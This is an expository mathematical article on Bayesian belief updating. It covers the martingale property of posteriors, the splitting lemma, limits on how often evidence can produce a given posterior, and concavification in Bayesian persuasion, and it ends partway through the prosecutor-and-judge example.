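# Which posterior beliefs a signal can produce, and how often: splitting a prior, the martingale constraint and concavification

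## Signals, posteriors and the rule that posteriors average to the prior

A person who is unsure whether something is true can work out, before seeing evidence, what they might believe afterwards. Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, gives one later belief for each thing the person might see. These later beliefs can be high or low, many or few, but their average, weighted by probability, must equal the person's current belief. Probabilists call a quantity with this property a martingale.

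The converse also holds. If the probability-weighted average of a list of possible later beliefs equals the present belief, some way of providing evidence produces exactly those beliefs with those probabilities. Game theorists call such a list a split of the present belief, and they call the result the splitting lemma. The theory of games in which one player knows more than another relies on this lemma, as does the economic theory of persuasion, in which one party decides what another will see. Anyone can also use it to check by arithmetic whether evidence could move a reasonable person's beliefs in a particular way.

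### Bayes's rule and the notation

The unknown fact is the *state*, written ω. The simplest case has two states, true and false. The *prior*, p, is the probability a person gives to "true" before seeing anything, which leaves 1 − p for "false". A *signal* is a rule that fixes, for each state, the probability of each *message* the person might see. We write π(m | ω) for the probability of message m when the state is ω. In each state these probabilities add up to one, because some message always arrives (silence counts as a message).

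In ordinary speech a signal is the single thing someone sees, but here it is the whole rule, and the single thing is called a message. The terminology also varies across the literature. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, lists "experiment", "information structure" and "data-generating process" among the other names for the same object.

After message m the person holds a *posterior*, q_m, their new probability for "true". Bayes's rule gives it as

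q_m = p π(m | true) / [ p π(m | true) + (1 − p) π(m | false) ].

The denominator is the total probability of message m, written λ_m, and the numerator is the part of that total that comes from the true state. The posterior is therefore the fraction of the time that the state is true when message m is sent. To compute it, the person has to know the signal as well as the message, since the same words mean different things from a careful source and a careless one.

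A medical test in Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, illustrates the rule. One person in a hundred has a condition, so p = 0.01. The test comes out positive for 95 per cent of people with the condition and 5 per cent of people without it. A positive result then has total probability 0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.059, of which 0.0095 comes from people with the condition. The posterior after a positive result is therefore 0.0095/0.059, or about 0.16. Liang uses the example to illustrate base-rate neglect, the mistake of looking only at the ratio of 95 to 5 and so putting the posterior far higher. After a negative result the posterior is 0.0005/0.941, or about 0.0005.

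The two-state analysis carries over to more than two states, except that the prior and each posterior are now lists of probabilities, one for each state ω. If p(ω) is the prior probability of ω, Bayes's rule becomes q_m(ω) = p(ω) π(m | ω) / λ_m, where λ_m is the sum of p(ω) π(m | ω) over all states.

It helps to picture a table with a row for each state and a column for each message. Each cell holds the probability that the state is ω and the message is m. Tomala (2021), in *Bayesian games, Repeated Games, Information Design and Persuasion*, writes the content of a cell in two ways, which in the present notation are

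p(ω) π(m | ω) = λ_m q_m(ω).

On the left, chance picks the state and then the message; on the right, it picks the message first, and the posterior gives the probability of each state. Each row of the table adds up to the prior for that state, and each column to the probability of that message. Dividing each row by its total gives the signal, and dividing a column by its total gives the posterior after that message. Both main results of this section come from reading the table by rows and by columns.

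### Why the posteriors must average to the prior

The law of total probability says that the probability of a state is the sum of its probabilities together with each possible message. Applied to the table, it gives the *martingale property* in three lines:

Σ_m λ_m q_m(ω) = Σ_m p(ω) π(m | ω), by the two ways of writing each cell;

Σ_m p(ω) π(m | ω) = p(ω) Σ_m π(m | ω), because p(ω) is the same for every message;

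p(ω) Σ_m π(m | ω) = p(ω), because some message always arrives.

The derivation starts with the expected posterior, on the left-hand side of the first line, and ends with the prior. In the medical test, the two cells in the row for people with the condition are 0.0095 and 0.0005, which add up to the prior, 0.01. Liang asks, in effect, why someone who expects more information to raise their confidence on average should wait for it, since they already have reason to be more confident. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, call a distribution of posteriors *Bayes plausible* when its average is the prior, a term still in use.

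The rule constrains only the average posterior, so a single posterior can be anywhere from 0 to 1. If the prior is 0.3, a signal that fully reveals the state moves it to 1 with probability 0.3 and to 0 with probability 0.7, so the person's belief is certain to move by at least 0.3.

Moves can also be lopsided. Someone with a prior of 0.9 can have a 90 per cent chance of rising to 0.95, provided that the other 10 per cent takes them down to 0.45. The likely small rise adds 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 to the average, and the unlikely large fall subtracts 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045. The medical test is lopsided in the other direction. For about 94 people in a hundred the probability falls below 0.01, while for about 6 it jumps from 0.01 to 0.16.

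I mean by this something that people often get wrong in conversation, so it is worth spelling out.

A Bayesian can consistently think "I will probably be more confident tomorrow", as the person at 0.9 does, but not "my confidence tomorrow will be higher on average". Only the mean of the posteriors has to equal the prior, so the most likely posterior or the median may be far from it.

### The splitting lemma

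By the martingale property, the posteriors that a signal produces must average to the prior. Often someone instead proposes a list of posteriors with probabilities and asks whether any signal would produce it. By the splitting lemma, some signal does whenever the posteriors, weighted by those probabilities, average to the prior.

To state it exactly, let the prior give every state a positive probability. Take posteriors q_1, …, q_k, all different, with positive weights λ_1, …, λ_k that add up to one, and suppose that Σ_m λ_m q_m(ω) = p(ω) for every state ω. Then the signal

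π(m | ω) = λ_m q_m(ω) / p(ω)

leads to posterior q_m with probability λ_m.

Solving the table identity for π gives the formula π(m | ω) = λ_m q_m(ω)/p(ω). The proof checks that this is a signal and that it produces each posterior q_m with probability λ_m. The entries are never negative, and the averaging condition makes them add up to Σ_m λ_m q_m(ω)/p(ω) = p(ω)/p(ω) = 1 in each state, so π is a signal. No other step uses that condition. The total probability of message m is Σ_ω p(ω) × λ_m q_m(ω)/p(ω) = λ_m Σ_ω q_m(ω) = λ_m, because the probabilities in a posterior add up to one. By Bayes's rule, the posterior after m is p(ω) π(m | ω)/λ_m = q_m(ω).

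If a state has prior probability zero, every posterior must also give it probability zero, because nonnegative numbers average to zero only if all of them are zero. The signal's message probabilities in that state can therefore be anything without affecting beliefs. More than one signal can also produce the same split because one message can be replaced with two, chosen between by a coin toss, and the person's beliefs would be the same after either. Apart from duplicate messages and states with prior probability zero, a split determines its signal completely.

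Together the two results determine which distributions of posteriors a signal can produce for a single person. For two states, Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2020) write in *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* that the martingale condition is both necessary and sufficient for some signal to produce a given distribution. The lemma assumes that a signal can depend on the state in any way, but real investigations rarely uncover the whole truth. Kamenica responds by redefining the state as the result of the most informative test available, and the assumption then involves no loss of generality.

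An exercise in Liang's notes illustrates the formula. The prior probability that the state is true is 1/3. The first message produces posterior 0 and arrives with probability 1/3, while the second produces posterior 1/2 and arrives with probability 2/3. When the state is true, the second message has probability (2/3 × 1/2)/(1/3) = 1. When the state is false, each message has probability 1/2. The first message can never arrive when the state is true because it leaves the person certain that the state is false.

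### A prior of 0.3 split three ways

The next example splits a prior of 0.3 into three posteriors: 0.1 with probability 0.5, 0.4 with probability 0.3, and 0.65 with probability 0.2. The average is 0.05 + 0.12 + 0.13 = 0.30, so the split is Bayes plausible and, by the lemma, some signal produces it. We call that signal's messages low, middle and high.

For the true state, divide each product λ_m q_m by the prior:

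- low: 0.05/0.3 = 0.167
- middle: 0.12/0.3 = 0.4
- high: 0.13/0.3 = 0.433

For the false state, use the probabilities of "false" throughout, which means 1 − q_m in place of q_m and 0.7 in place of 0.3:

- low: 0.5 × 0.9/0.7 = 0.643
- middle: 0.3 × 0.6/0.7 = 0.257
- high: 0.2 × 0.35/0.7 = 0.1

| Message | Posterior | Weight | Probability if true | Probability if false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.643 |
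| Middle | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.257 |
| High | 0.65 | 0.2 | 0.433 | 0.1 |
| Total | | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Bayes's rule confirms the result. After "low" the posterior is (0.3 × 0.167)/(0.3 × 0.167 + 0.7 × 0.643) = 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. After "middle" it is 0.12/(0.12 + 0.18) = 0.4, and after "high" it is 0.13/(0.13 + 0.07) = 0.65. To run this signal, someone who can see the state draws a message at random, using the "true" column of probabilities when the state is true and the "false" column when it is false.

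The same calculation can be done in whole numbers, with a thousand similar cases, 300 true and 700 false. Of the true ones, 50 produce "low", 120 "middle" and 130 "high". Of the false ones, 450 produce "low", 180 "middle" and 70 "high". So 200 cases produce "high", and 130 of them, or 65 per cent, are true. Kamenica describes Bayesian beliefs as well calibrated in this sense, meaning that among all the cases in which a person assigns a given probability to the state being true, it should turn out true in that share of them.

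The martingale property concerns the average computed by someone who holds the prior and doesn't know the state. Among the 300 true cases the average posterior is about 0.458, and among the 700 false cases it is about 0.232. Evidence therefore tends to move people towards the truth, and an onlooker who already knows the state can predict the direction. The person with the prior can't, because they have to weight the two groups by 0.3 and 0.7, which gives an average of 0.3 × 0.458 + 0.7 × 0.232 ≈ 0.3, the same as the prior.

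### How an impossible split shows itself

With the same prior and three posteriors, weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give an average posterior of 0.04 + 0.12 + 0.195 = 0.355, which differs from the prior of 0.3. The formula then gives signal probabilities of 0.133, 0.4 and 0.65 in the true state, which add up to 1.183, and 0.514, 0.257 and 0.15 in the false state, which add up to 0.921. No signal can have these probabilities, because they must add up to 1 in each state.

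Each total is the claimed average for that state divided by the state's prior, which gives 0.355/0.3 and 0.645/0.7. With two states, if one total is too small, the other is too large. With three or more, the check has to cover each state, because the average can be right for one and wrong for the others.

Checking the posteriors alone will not catch the error. Bayes's rule applied to the faulty figures for "high" gives 0.195/(0.195 + 0.105) = 0.65, as claimed. The other two messages also give the claimed posteriors, because the formula guarantees these ratios whether or not the weights make sense. The error shows up only in the totals within each state. Rescaling the figures within each state so that they add up to one does not rescue the claim. It produces a genuine signal, but with different weights and posteriors of about 0.080, 0.342 and 0.591, which average to 0.3 as they must.

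If a claim gives posteriors but no weights, we can still check whether the prior lies between the lowest posterior and the highest. It can equal one of those ends only if the belief never moves. A prior of 0.3 cannot split into 0.35, 0.5 and 0.8, whatever the weights, because all three are higher. Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, gives the example of a weather forecaster who announces one evening that the chance of rain is 50 per cent, although under the forecaster's own procedures every possible set of overnight data would bring the figure below 20 per cent by morning. The evening figure fails the check before any data come in. If the prior lies strictly between two of the posteriors, some choice of weights will work, but the full check requires the actual weights.

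Philosophers know the rule in two main forms. Van Fraassen's General Reflection Principle is the range condition just given. In *Distorted Reflection*, Briggs describes Reflection roughly as the requirement that current credence equal expected future credence, and notes apparent counterexamples. The essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* uses its title as the name for the averaging rule, and applies the rule to witch trials in which a good life and a wicked life both counted as proof of guilt.

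### Where the lemma comes from

The statistician David Blackwell had the result for equally likely states in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951). He wanted to know when one experiment is more informative than another, whatever decision a statistician has to make. To compare experiments, he replaced each one with a "standard experiment" whose outcome is a list of probabilities over the N states, in effect a posterior under a uniform prior. These standard experiments correspond to the probability distributions over such lists with mean (1/N, …, 1/N). To get the probability of each posterior in a given state, Blackwell multiplied the posterior's weight by N times the probability it gives to that state, which is the splitting formula with p(ω) = 1/N.

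Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler arrived at the lemma in the 1960s while studying repeated games in which one player knows which game the two are playing and the other has to infer it from the first player's moves. They presented the work in reports to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, dated 1966 to 1968, which game theorists cited for decades but could rarely obtain before a 1995 book collected them. In *Reviews and Comments*, a review of that book, Sorin writes that, by their lemma, the informed player can make the other's beliefs follow any martingale.

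Kamenica and Gentzkow brought the result to a much wider audience of economists, and they acknowledge that others had noticed it earlier. In their problem, a sender chooses a signal to influence what a receiver does. The set of all signals is large and hard to search, but by the lemma the sender can search over splits of the prior instead. A geometric construction called concavification then finds the best split.

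## Finding how probable a given posterior can be made

The splitting lemma starts from a complete list of posteriors and their probabilities, but people often have only one posterior in mind. For example, a doctor may wonder how likely a new test is to raise the probability of a diagnosis to 90 per cent, or a forecaster may say that by Friday they will probably think rain more likely than not. A posterior can have a given probability only if the remaining probability can go to beliefs that bring the average back to the prior.

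### The condition and its proof

Some signal produces the posterior q with probability λ exactly when

λ q(ω) ≤ p(ω) for every state ω.

If a signal produces q with probability λ, the table of states and messages has λq(ω) in the cell for state ω and the message leading to q. The row for ω adds up to p(ω) and no cell is negative, so λq(ω) can't be larger than p(ω). If several messages lead to q, the same argument applies to the sum of their cells.

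For the converse, suppose the inequality holds in every state and λ is less than 1. Take away from the prior the part that q uses, and rescale what remains:

r(ω) = (p(ω) − λ q(ω)) / (1 − λ).

The inequality guarantees that r(ω) is never negative. Its values add up to (1 − λ)/(1 − λ) = 1, because p and q each add up to one. So r is itself a belief, the *leftover belief*, and λq + (1 − λ)r = p. The posteriors q and r, with weights λ and 1 − λ, are therefore a split of the prior, and the lemma supplies the signal. If λ is 1, the inequality forces q to equal p, and the signal is uninformative. (There is one small wrinkle. When q is the prior, r is the prior too, so the person's belief never moves. To leave them at an uncertain prior with probability λ only, reveal the state in the remaining cases.)

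Diaconis and Zabell (1982), in *Updating Subjective Probability*, proved this result using the same leftover belief, but to answer a different question. They wanted to know when a change of opinion could have come from learning that some event had happened, even if the person cannot describe the event. In their example, a listener hears Shakespeare on the radio and comes to think that the reader is probably Olivier and not Gielgud, but could not list the features of the voice that led to this conclusion. They showed that such a shift can come from conditioning on an event if and only if, for some constant B, no state's new probability is more than B times its old one. In their proof the event has probability 1/B, which corresponds to λ.

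With finitely many states, this requirement is weak. Huttegger (2024) points out in *Superconditioning* that it is then met whenever every state with positive probability afterwards had positive probability before. Almost any single change of mind could therefore have come from evidence, and the condition is restrictive only once someone specifies how probable the change was.

### The largest possible probability

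Dividing the inequality by q(ω) gives λ ≤ p(ω)/q(ω) in every state to which q gives positive probability. The largest λ that satisfies all of these at once is the smallest of the ratios:

maximum λ = min p(ω)/q(ω), over states with q(ω) > 0.

The ratio is smallest for the state whose probability grows by the largest factor, which we can call the limiting state. A signal can double a state's probability with a chance of at most one half, and raise it tenfold with a chance of at most one tenth. If the prior gives zero probability to a state to which q gives positive probability, the maximum is zero.

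At the maximum, λq(ω) = p(ω) in the limiting state, so the message for q always arrives when that state is the true one. The leftover belief, which the person holds when the message doesn't arrive, therefore gives that state probability zero. *Playing it Safe* (2023), a paper on which actions appeal to risk-averse people, uses this construction in a proof. The proof puts the largest feasible weight on a chosen belief, so the leftover belief lies on the boundary of the set of beliefs. It then splits the leftover belief again so that the person learns the state outright. This second split doesn't change the probability of the chosen belief.

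With two states, the limiting state depends on the direction of the move. If the belief rises, "true" is the state that grows, and the maximum is p/q. If it falls, "false" grows, and the maximum is (1 − p)/(1 − q). From a prior of 0.3:

| Target posterior | Maximum probability | Leftover belief | Chance of the message if true | Chance of the message if false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0.429 |
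| 0.9 | 0.333 | 0 | 1 | 0.048 |
| 0.1 | 0.778 | 1 | 0.259 | 1 |

The 0.6 is also the conviction rate that a prosecutor achieves in an example by Kamenica and Gentzkow. In the last row, the probability of "true" falls by two thirds, yet the chance of this can be almost 78 per cent because the probability of "false" only has to grow from 0.7 to 0.9.

Real evidence usually produces a posterior with less than the maximum probability. Rearranging Bayes's rule gives λ = [p(ω)/q(ω)] × π(m | ω), so the actual probability of a posterior is the maximum multiplied by the chance of the message in the limiting state. In Liang's medical test, a positive result raised the probability of the condition from 0.01 to about 0.161. No test could do that for more than 0.01/0.161, or 6.2 per cent, of people. The actual test does it for 5.9 per cent, which is 95 per cent of the maximum, because it misses one in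 twenty people who have the condition.

### More than two states

Take a prior of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) over three states and a target posterior of (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). The ratios are 2.5, 1.5 and 1/3, so the maximum is 1/3. The leftover belief has probability 2/3 and equals

( (0.5 − 0.0667)/0.6667, (0.3 − 0.0667)/0.6667, (0.2 − 0.2)/0.6667 ) = (0.65, 0.35, 0).

The message that produces the target posterior arrives with probability 0.133 in state one, 0.222 in state two and 1 in state three. Weighted by the prior, these probabilities average to 1/3, the message's overall probability.

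Only the limiting state affects the maximum. Here the target gives 0.6 to state three and divides the other 0.4 equally, but any other division would give the same answer, because neither of the other states' probabilities could come close to tripling. Finding the limiting state still requires checking every state. Suppose someone starting from the same prior expects to hold (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) with probability one half. The probability of state three has not moved and that of state one has fallen, so checking only those two would reveal no problem. But in state two, λq is 0.35, which exceeds the prior of 0.3, so the maximum is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43.

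Diaconis and Zabell quote a 1901 puzzle from Whitworth in which news about a race raises the chance of one runner, A, from 2/11 to 1/2. The other runners' chances each shrink to 11/18 of what they were, so A is the limiting state. Before the news, the chance of hearing something that would raise A's chance to 1/2 was at most (2/11)/(1/2), or 4/11.

With infinitely many states, the ratios may have no smallest member. The maximum probability of producing q is then their greatest lower bound, which can be zero even if q gives no probability to any state the prior excludes. Diaconis and Zabell's example compares two distributions over the whole numbers. The geometric distribution, which describes the number of failures before a first success, has a much fatter tail than the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events. No evidence can take a person from a Poisson prior to a geometric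 posterior, because the probabilities of large numbers would have to grow by unlimited factors. A signal can always take a person from a geometric prior to a Poisson posterior. For instance, if the prior gives the number k probability 1/2^(k+1), a signal can produce a Poisson posterior with mean 1 with probability at most e/4, about 0.68. This is the smallest ratio, which occurs at both k = 1 and k = 2.

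### Which posteriors a given probability allows

The same inequality can be read with λ fixed and q unknown. In two states it says that λq ≤ p and λ(1 − q) ≤ 1 − p. Solving each for q gives the range

max(0, (p − 1 + λ)/λ) ≤ q ≤ min(1, p/λ).

A person at 0.3 who says "I will end up at q with 80 per cent probability" can mean any q from 0.125 to 0.375. The range for other probabilities, from the same prior, is:

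| Probability λ | Lowest posterior | Highest posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.263 | 0.316 |
| 0.9 | 0.222 | 0.333 |
| 0.8 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.429 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 or less | 0 | 1 |

As long as neither end of the range is cut off at 0 or 1, its width is (1 − λ)/λ whatever the prior. If someone has a 95 per cent chance of holding a particular belief tomorrow, that belief must lie within about 0.05 of the one they hold today. When λ is at most the smaller of p and 1 − p, every posterior is available.

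With more states, q(ω) is capped at p(ω)/λ for each state ω, and q can be any belief within these caps. For the prior (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and λ = 0.8, the caps are 0.625, 0.375 and 0.25. The beliefs that satisfy them form a triangle with corners at (0.375, 0.375, 0.25), (0.625, 0.125, 0.25) and (0.625, 0.375, 0). At each corner, the leftover belief puts probability 1 on a single state.

λ is an overall probability, averaged across the states. Salcedo (2019), in *Persuading part of an audience*, studies a stricter requirement, in which a sender who talks privately to many people wants at least a share γ of them to hold a given belief in every state. In one example, a politician needs half the voters plus one, and each voter will support the politician if they think the good state more likely than not. When the state is good, the politician tells everyone so. When it is bad, the politician picks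 a bare majority at random and tells them it is good. In a large electorate with a prior of 0.4, voters who hear "good" raise their belief in the good state to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5), or about 0.57, so the politician wins in both states. This strategy works for any prior above one third.

In the notation used here, Salcedo's condition requires the smallest of the ratios p(ω)/q(ω) to be at least γ times the largest. For a prior of 0.3 and a share γ of 0.8, this allows posteriors only from about 0.255 to 0.349, well inside the range from 0.125 to 0.375. To produce 0.375 with overall probability 0.8, a signal must send the corresponding message always when the state is true but only 71 per cent of the time when it is false, which is below the 80 per cent that Salcedo's condition requires.

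### Prescribing several posteriors at once

Suppose someone names several posteriors q_1, …, q_k and wants each to occur with its own probability λ_i, leaving open what happens the rest of the time. The probabilities must add up to no more than one, and the condition becomes

Σ_i λ_i q_i(ω) ≤ p(ω) for every state ω.

The earlier proof still works with Σ_i λ_i q_i(ω) in place of λq(ω), and the leftover belief is now (p − Σ_i λ_i q_i)/(1 − Σ_i λ_i). Each posterior q_i uses λ_i q_i(ω) of the prior probability of state ω, and together the posteriors can't use more than p(ω).

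From a prior of 0.3, a signal can produce a posterior of 0.9 with any probability up to 1/3, or 0.5 with any probability up to 0.6. It can't produce 0.9 with probability 0.2 and 0.5 with probability 0.3 together, because the hypothesis would then be true with probability at least 0.18 + 0.15 = 0.33, which exceeds the prior. Lowering the probability of 0.5 to 0.2 reduces this total to 0.28. The two posteriors then require the hypothesis to be false with probability at least 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.12, which is below 0.7, so the combination is feasible. The remaining probability of 0.6 goes to a posterior of 0.02/0.6, or about 0.033. If 0.9 has probability 0.2, the highest possible probability of 0.5 is (0.3 − 0.18)/0.5 = 0.24, and the remaining posterior is then 0.

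When the posteriors' probabilities add up to one, both sides of the inequality have the same total across states. The inequality can then hold in every state only as an equality, which is the martingale property. Huttegger proves this case as an extension of Diaconis and Zabell's theorem and concludes that if no weights make the posteriors average to the prior, then no event, even one the person could not put into words, would explain the shift as learning, and the shift is, to a first approximation, irrational.

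### Two posteriors, one on each side of the prior

The commonest split in practice has two posteriors, a below the prior and b above it. If b has weight λ, the average is λb + (1 − λ)a. Setting this equal to p gives

λ = (p − a)/(b − a).

The probability of the upper posterior is the distance from the lower posterior to the prior, divided by the distance between the two posteriors. If the prior is 0.3 and the posteriors are 0.1 and 0.5, each occurs with probability one half. If the lower posterior is 0 instead, the probability of the upper one rises to 0.6, because a larger fall in belief can balance more frequent rises.

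Sometimes the escape probability is what someone claims, and the lower posterior is missing. Solving the same equation for a gives

a = (p − λb)/(1 − λ),

which is the leftover belief again. Imagine a manager who is 70 per cent confident that a project will succeed and thinks a review will probably raise this to 90 per cent. If "probably" means 60 per cent, a bad review has to bring the manager down to (0.7 − 0.54)/0.4 = 0.4. At 70 per cent it has to bring them down to about 0.23, and at 75 per cent to 0.1. At 80 per cent the formula gives −0.1, so the claim is impossible, and the limit is 0.7/0.9, or about 78 per cent. Asking people what they would believe after the disappointing result is therefore a good way to find out whether they have thought about the rise. If there are several disappointing results, a is the average of the beliefs that follow them, and some of those beliefs may be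 higher.

With three or more states, two posteriors can split the prior only if it lies on the line between them. The formula then gives the same weight in every state where the two posteriors differ. For (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) and (0.65, 0.35, 0) with the prior (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the weight on (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) is 0.15/0.45, 0.05/0.15 and 0.2/0.6, all equal to 1/3. If the weights differed across states, splitting the prior would require another posterior.

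### Posteriors at or above a threshold

People who say that they may become 90 per cent sure usually mean at least 90 per cent. They are describing a region of beliefs, and one might expect it to be easier to hit than a single point. For a threshold above the prior it is no easier. Let s be the total probability of all posteriors at or above q. Each of these contributes at least q times its own probability to the average, so together they contribute at least qs. The other posteriors contribute nothing negative, and the whole average is p. Therefore qs ≤ p, and

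s ≤ p/q.

A signal attains this bound only if every posterior in the region is exactly q and every posterior outside it is 0. Because the posteriors must average to p, any posterior above q reduces how often the signal can reach the region. For a threshold q below the prior, the same argument applied to "false" shows that the probability of a posterior at or below q is at most (1 − p)/(1 − q).

The argument applies Markov's inequality, which limits how often a nonnegative quantity can exceed a multiple of its mean. *Beyond Unbounded Beliefs* (2021), a paper on social learning, proves a general result of the same kind: if the prior gives a set of states high probability, any Bayes plausible distribution must put high probability on posteriors that also give that set high probability. For a single claim with a prior of 0.99, the chance that the posterior is 0.9 or below is at most 0.01/0.1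 = 0.1, so the posterior stays above 0.9 with probability at least 0.9.

*Persuasion with Coarse Communication* (2019) derives the bound for a receiver who takes a certain action only when the probability of a matching state reaches some threshold. One signal can sometimes reach the bound for several such regions of posteriors. From the prior (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the chance of giving state two at least 0.6 is at most 1/2, and for state three it is at most 1/3. A signal reaches both maximums if it produces the posterior (0.4, 0.6, 0) with probability 1/2, (0.4, 0, 0.6) with probability 1/3, and certainty of state one otherwise. This is possible because each region uses mainly the prior probability of a different state, whereas two high posteriors for a single claim both use the prior probability of that claim.

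If a region has parts on both sides of the prior, a signal can make the posterior certain to land in it. From a prior of 0.3, the chance of ending at 0.9 or above is at most 1/3, but the chance of ending either there or at 0.1 or below can be 1. One signal that does this gives 0.9 with probability 0.25 and 0.1 with probability 0.75, so a person can be certain beforehand that they will become confident, but not in which direction.

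### How often a false claim can reach a high posterior

All the probabilities up to this point are overall probabilities. A sceptic may want a different figure, the chance that evidence would raise belief to q if the claim were in fact false. The signal formula from the splitting lemma gives it, and Arieli, Babichenko and Sandomirskiy (2024), in *Feasible Conditional Belief Distributions*, use the same formula to convert overall probabilities into probabilities within a state. For the false state the conversion factor is (1 − q)/(1 − p). Since the overall probability of a rise to q is at most p/q,

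probability of reaching q when the claim is false ≤ p(1 − q) / ( q(1 − p) ).

This bound is the prior odds on the claim divided by the posterior odds. It also limits the total probability, in the false state, of all messages that produce a posterior at or above q. If message m produces posterior q_m, Bayes's rule gives P(m | false) = P(m | true) × p/(1 − p) × (1 − q_m)/q_m. For these messages, the last fraction is at most (1 − q)/q, and their probabilities in the true state sum to at most one.

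Statisticians have the same bound in a form that needs no prior. The likelihood ratio of some data is the probability of the data if the claim is true, divided by their probability if it is false. When the claim is false, the chance of getting data with a likelihood ratio of k or more is at most 1/k. The statistician Richard Royall, who argued that likelihood ratios are the proper measure of evidence, used this to put a limit on how often evidence can mislead. The two bounds agree because the likelihood ratio is the factor by which evidence multiplies the odds. Raising the probability from 0.3 to 0.9 takes the odds from 3/7 to 9, which requires a ratio of 21, and the formula gives 0.03/0.63 = 1/21. In the medical test the ratio is 19, so at most 1 in 19 healthy people could get a positive result that strong, and 1 in 20 actually do.

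Fowlie (2021), in *Derivation of Kerridge's law*, derives the Bayesian form for any prior, extending a result that Kerridge published in 1963 for equally plausible hypotheses. The chance that the true hypothesis ends with a posterior of x or less is at most x/(1 − x) times the prior odds against it, whatever rule decides when to stop collecting data. With ten equally plausible hypotheses, for example, the true one falls to 1 per cent or below with probability at most 9/99, or 1/11. The bound is weak if the true hypothesis had a very low prior probability, because the prior odds against it are then large.

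If the claim is true, no such limit applies to the chance that its posterior rises, which can be as high as 1. Hart and Rinott (2020), in *Posterior Probabilities*, prove more generally that high posteriors for a state are more probable, and low ones less probable, given that the state is true than under the prior. This is because the conversion factor for the true state is q/p, which increases with q.

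These figures are easy to mix up. Suppose there are 2,100 cases with a prior of 0.3, so 630 are true and 1,470 are false, and a signal produces a posterior of 0.9 as often as possible. All 630 true cases reach 0.9, and so do 70 of the false ones. The overall chance of reaching 0.9 is 700/2,100, or 1/3. Among false cases, it is 70/1,470, or 1/21. The chance that a case is both false and at 0.9 is 70/2,100, or 1/30. Among the cases at 0.9, 70/700, or 1/10, are false. A phrase like "the risk of being misled" could mean any of the last three.

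Confusing the overall bound on a posterior's probability with the bound that applies when the hypothesis is false leads to wrong verdicts on claims. A researcher at 0.3 who expects an experiment to take them to 0.9 with probability 0.3 is within the overall limit of 1/3. The limit of 1/21 applies only if the hypothesis is false, so a colleague who cites it against the researcher is ignoring the 30 per cent chance that the hypothesis is true. The opposite mistake is to apply the limit of 1/3 to false hypotheses. A claim that a signal takes belief in a false hypothesis from 0.3 to 0.9 a quarter of the time would pass that check, although the rate is more than five times what Bayes's rule allows.

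## Choosing the best split by concavification

Any prior strictly between 0 and 1 can be split in infinitely many ways, and a sender who wants to influence a receiver may do much better with some splits than with others. Concavification is a way to find the best split from a graph, provided the sender fixes the signal in advance and cannot alter or hide the message afterwards.

### The procedure for two states

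1. For each belief q from 0 to 1, find the receiver's best action. The expected payoff from an action is a straight line in q, so the best action changes only where two lines cross.
2. Work out v(q), the sender's expected payoff when the receiver holds belief q and takes that action. If the sender cares only about the action, v is flat between the crossings and jumps at them.
3. Draw the concave closure V, the smallest concave function that is nowhere below v. It has the shape of a string pulled tight over the graph of v from one end to the other.
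4. Read off V(p), the best value the sender can get. If V is above v at the prior, the string is straight there. Follow it in both directions to the nearest points where it touches v. These are the two posteriors.
5. Calculate their weights from the distances to the prior, as for any split into two, and the message probabilities from the splitting formula.

When v consists of straight pieces, V can be found by arithmetic instead of by drawing. The procedure is to calculate the slope from belief 0 to each later point where a piece begins or ends, move to the point with the highest slope, or the furthest such point if several tie, and repeat from there until reaching belief 1. The points visited are the corners of V.

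### Why V(p) is the best attainable value

The graph of v is a set of points (q, v(q)). Its *convex hull* is the set of all weighted averages of those points. If we average points with beliefs q_m, using weights λ_m, we get the point

( Σ_m λ_m q_m , Σ_m λ_m v(q_m) ).

The first coordinate is the average posterior, and the second is the sender's expected payoff. A split of p that is worth z to the sender therefore gives a point (p, z) in the hull. Conversely, any point (p, z) in the hull is a weighted average of points on the graph. The beliefs at those points, with the same weights, form a split of p, and by the splitting lemma some signal produces it. So the values available from the prior p are the heights of the hull above p, and the best is the height of the top edge, which Kamenica and Gentzkow define as V(p).

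It remains to show that the top edge is the smallest concave function nowhere below v. It is concave because the hull is convex, and it is nowhere below v because the hull contains the graph. Now let W be any other concave function nowhere below v. For every split of p,

W(p) ≥ Σ_m λ_m W(q_m) ≥ Σ_m λ_m v(q_m).

So W(p) is at least as large as every available value, and hence at least V(p).

Because a straight line is concave, the same inequality gives a quick way to check whether a split is optimal. If a straight line is nowhere below v, no split can be worth more than the line's height at the prior. If the payoffs at both posteriors of a proposed split lie on that line, the split achieves this maximum and is optimal.

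Two posteriors are enough when there are two states, because the top edge of a flat figure consists of corners and the segments between them. The sender gains nothing by splitting either posterior again, because V and v are equal at both. With any number of states, the sender never needs more messages than the receiver has actions. If two messages lead to the same action, the sender can merge them. The action was best after each message, so it is still best after the merged one, and the receiver behaves as before in every state.

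### The prosecutor and the judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example has a prosecutor as sender and a judge as receiver. The state is whether the defendant is guilty, and both initially assign guilt a probability of 0.3. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate and must report the full outcome. The judge gets 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, while the prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty.

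At belief q, the judge has an expected payoff of q from convicting and 1 − q from acquitting, so the judge convicts when q is at least 0.5. The prosecutor's payoff v is therefore 0 when q is below 0.5 and 1 otherwise. Its concavification V rises in a straight line from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1) and is then flat, so V(q) = 2q up to 0.5 and 1 afterwards. At the prior of 0.3, V is 0.6, although v is 0.

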